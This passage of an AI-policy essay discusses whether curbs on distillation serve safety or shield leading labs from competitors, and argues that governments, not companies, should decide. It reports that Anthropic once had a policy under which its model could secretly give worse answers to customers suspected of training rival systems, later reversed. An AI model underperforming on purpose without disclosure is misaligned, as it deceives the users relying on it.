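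Measures against the spread of dangerous abilities could also strengthen the leaders. Shortly before the July letter appeared, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while saying it had never advocated a ban on open weights, as Willison noted. Blocking distillation would slow some dangerous followers, but it would also protect Anthropic from competitors. Konwinski objects to leaving such decisions to the companies. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could secretly make its model's answers worse for customers who seemed to be training competing systems, and reversed it only after researchers criticised it. In the mixed case, governments rather than the two leaders would therefore need to decide which restrictions on followers were necessary for safety.
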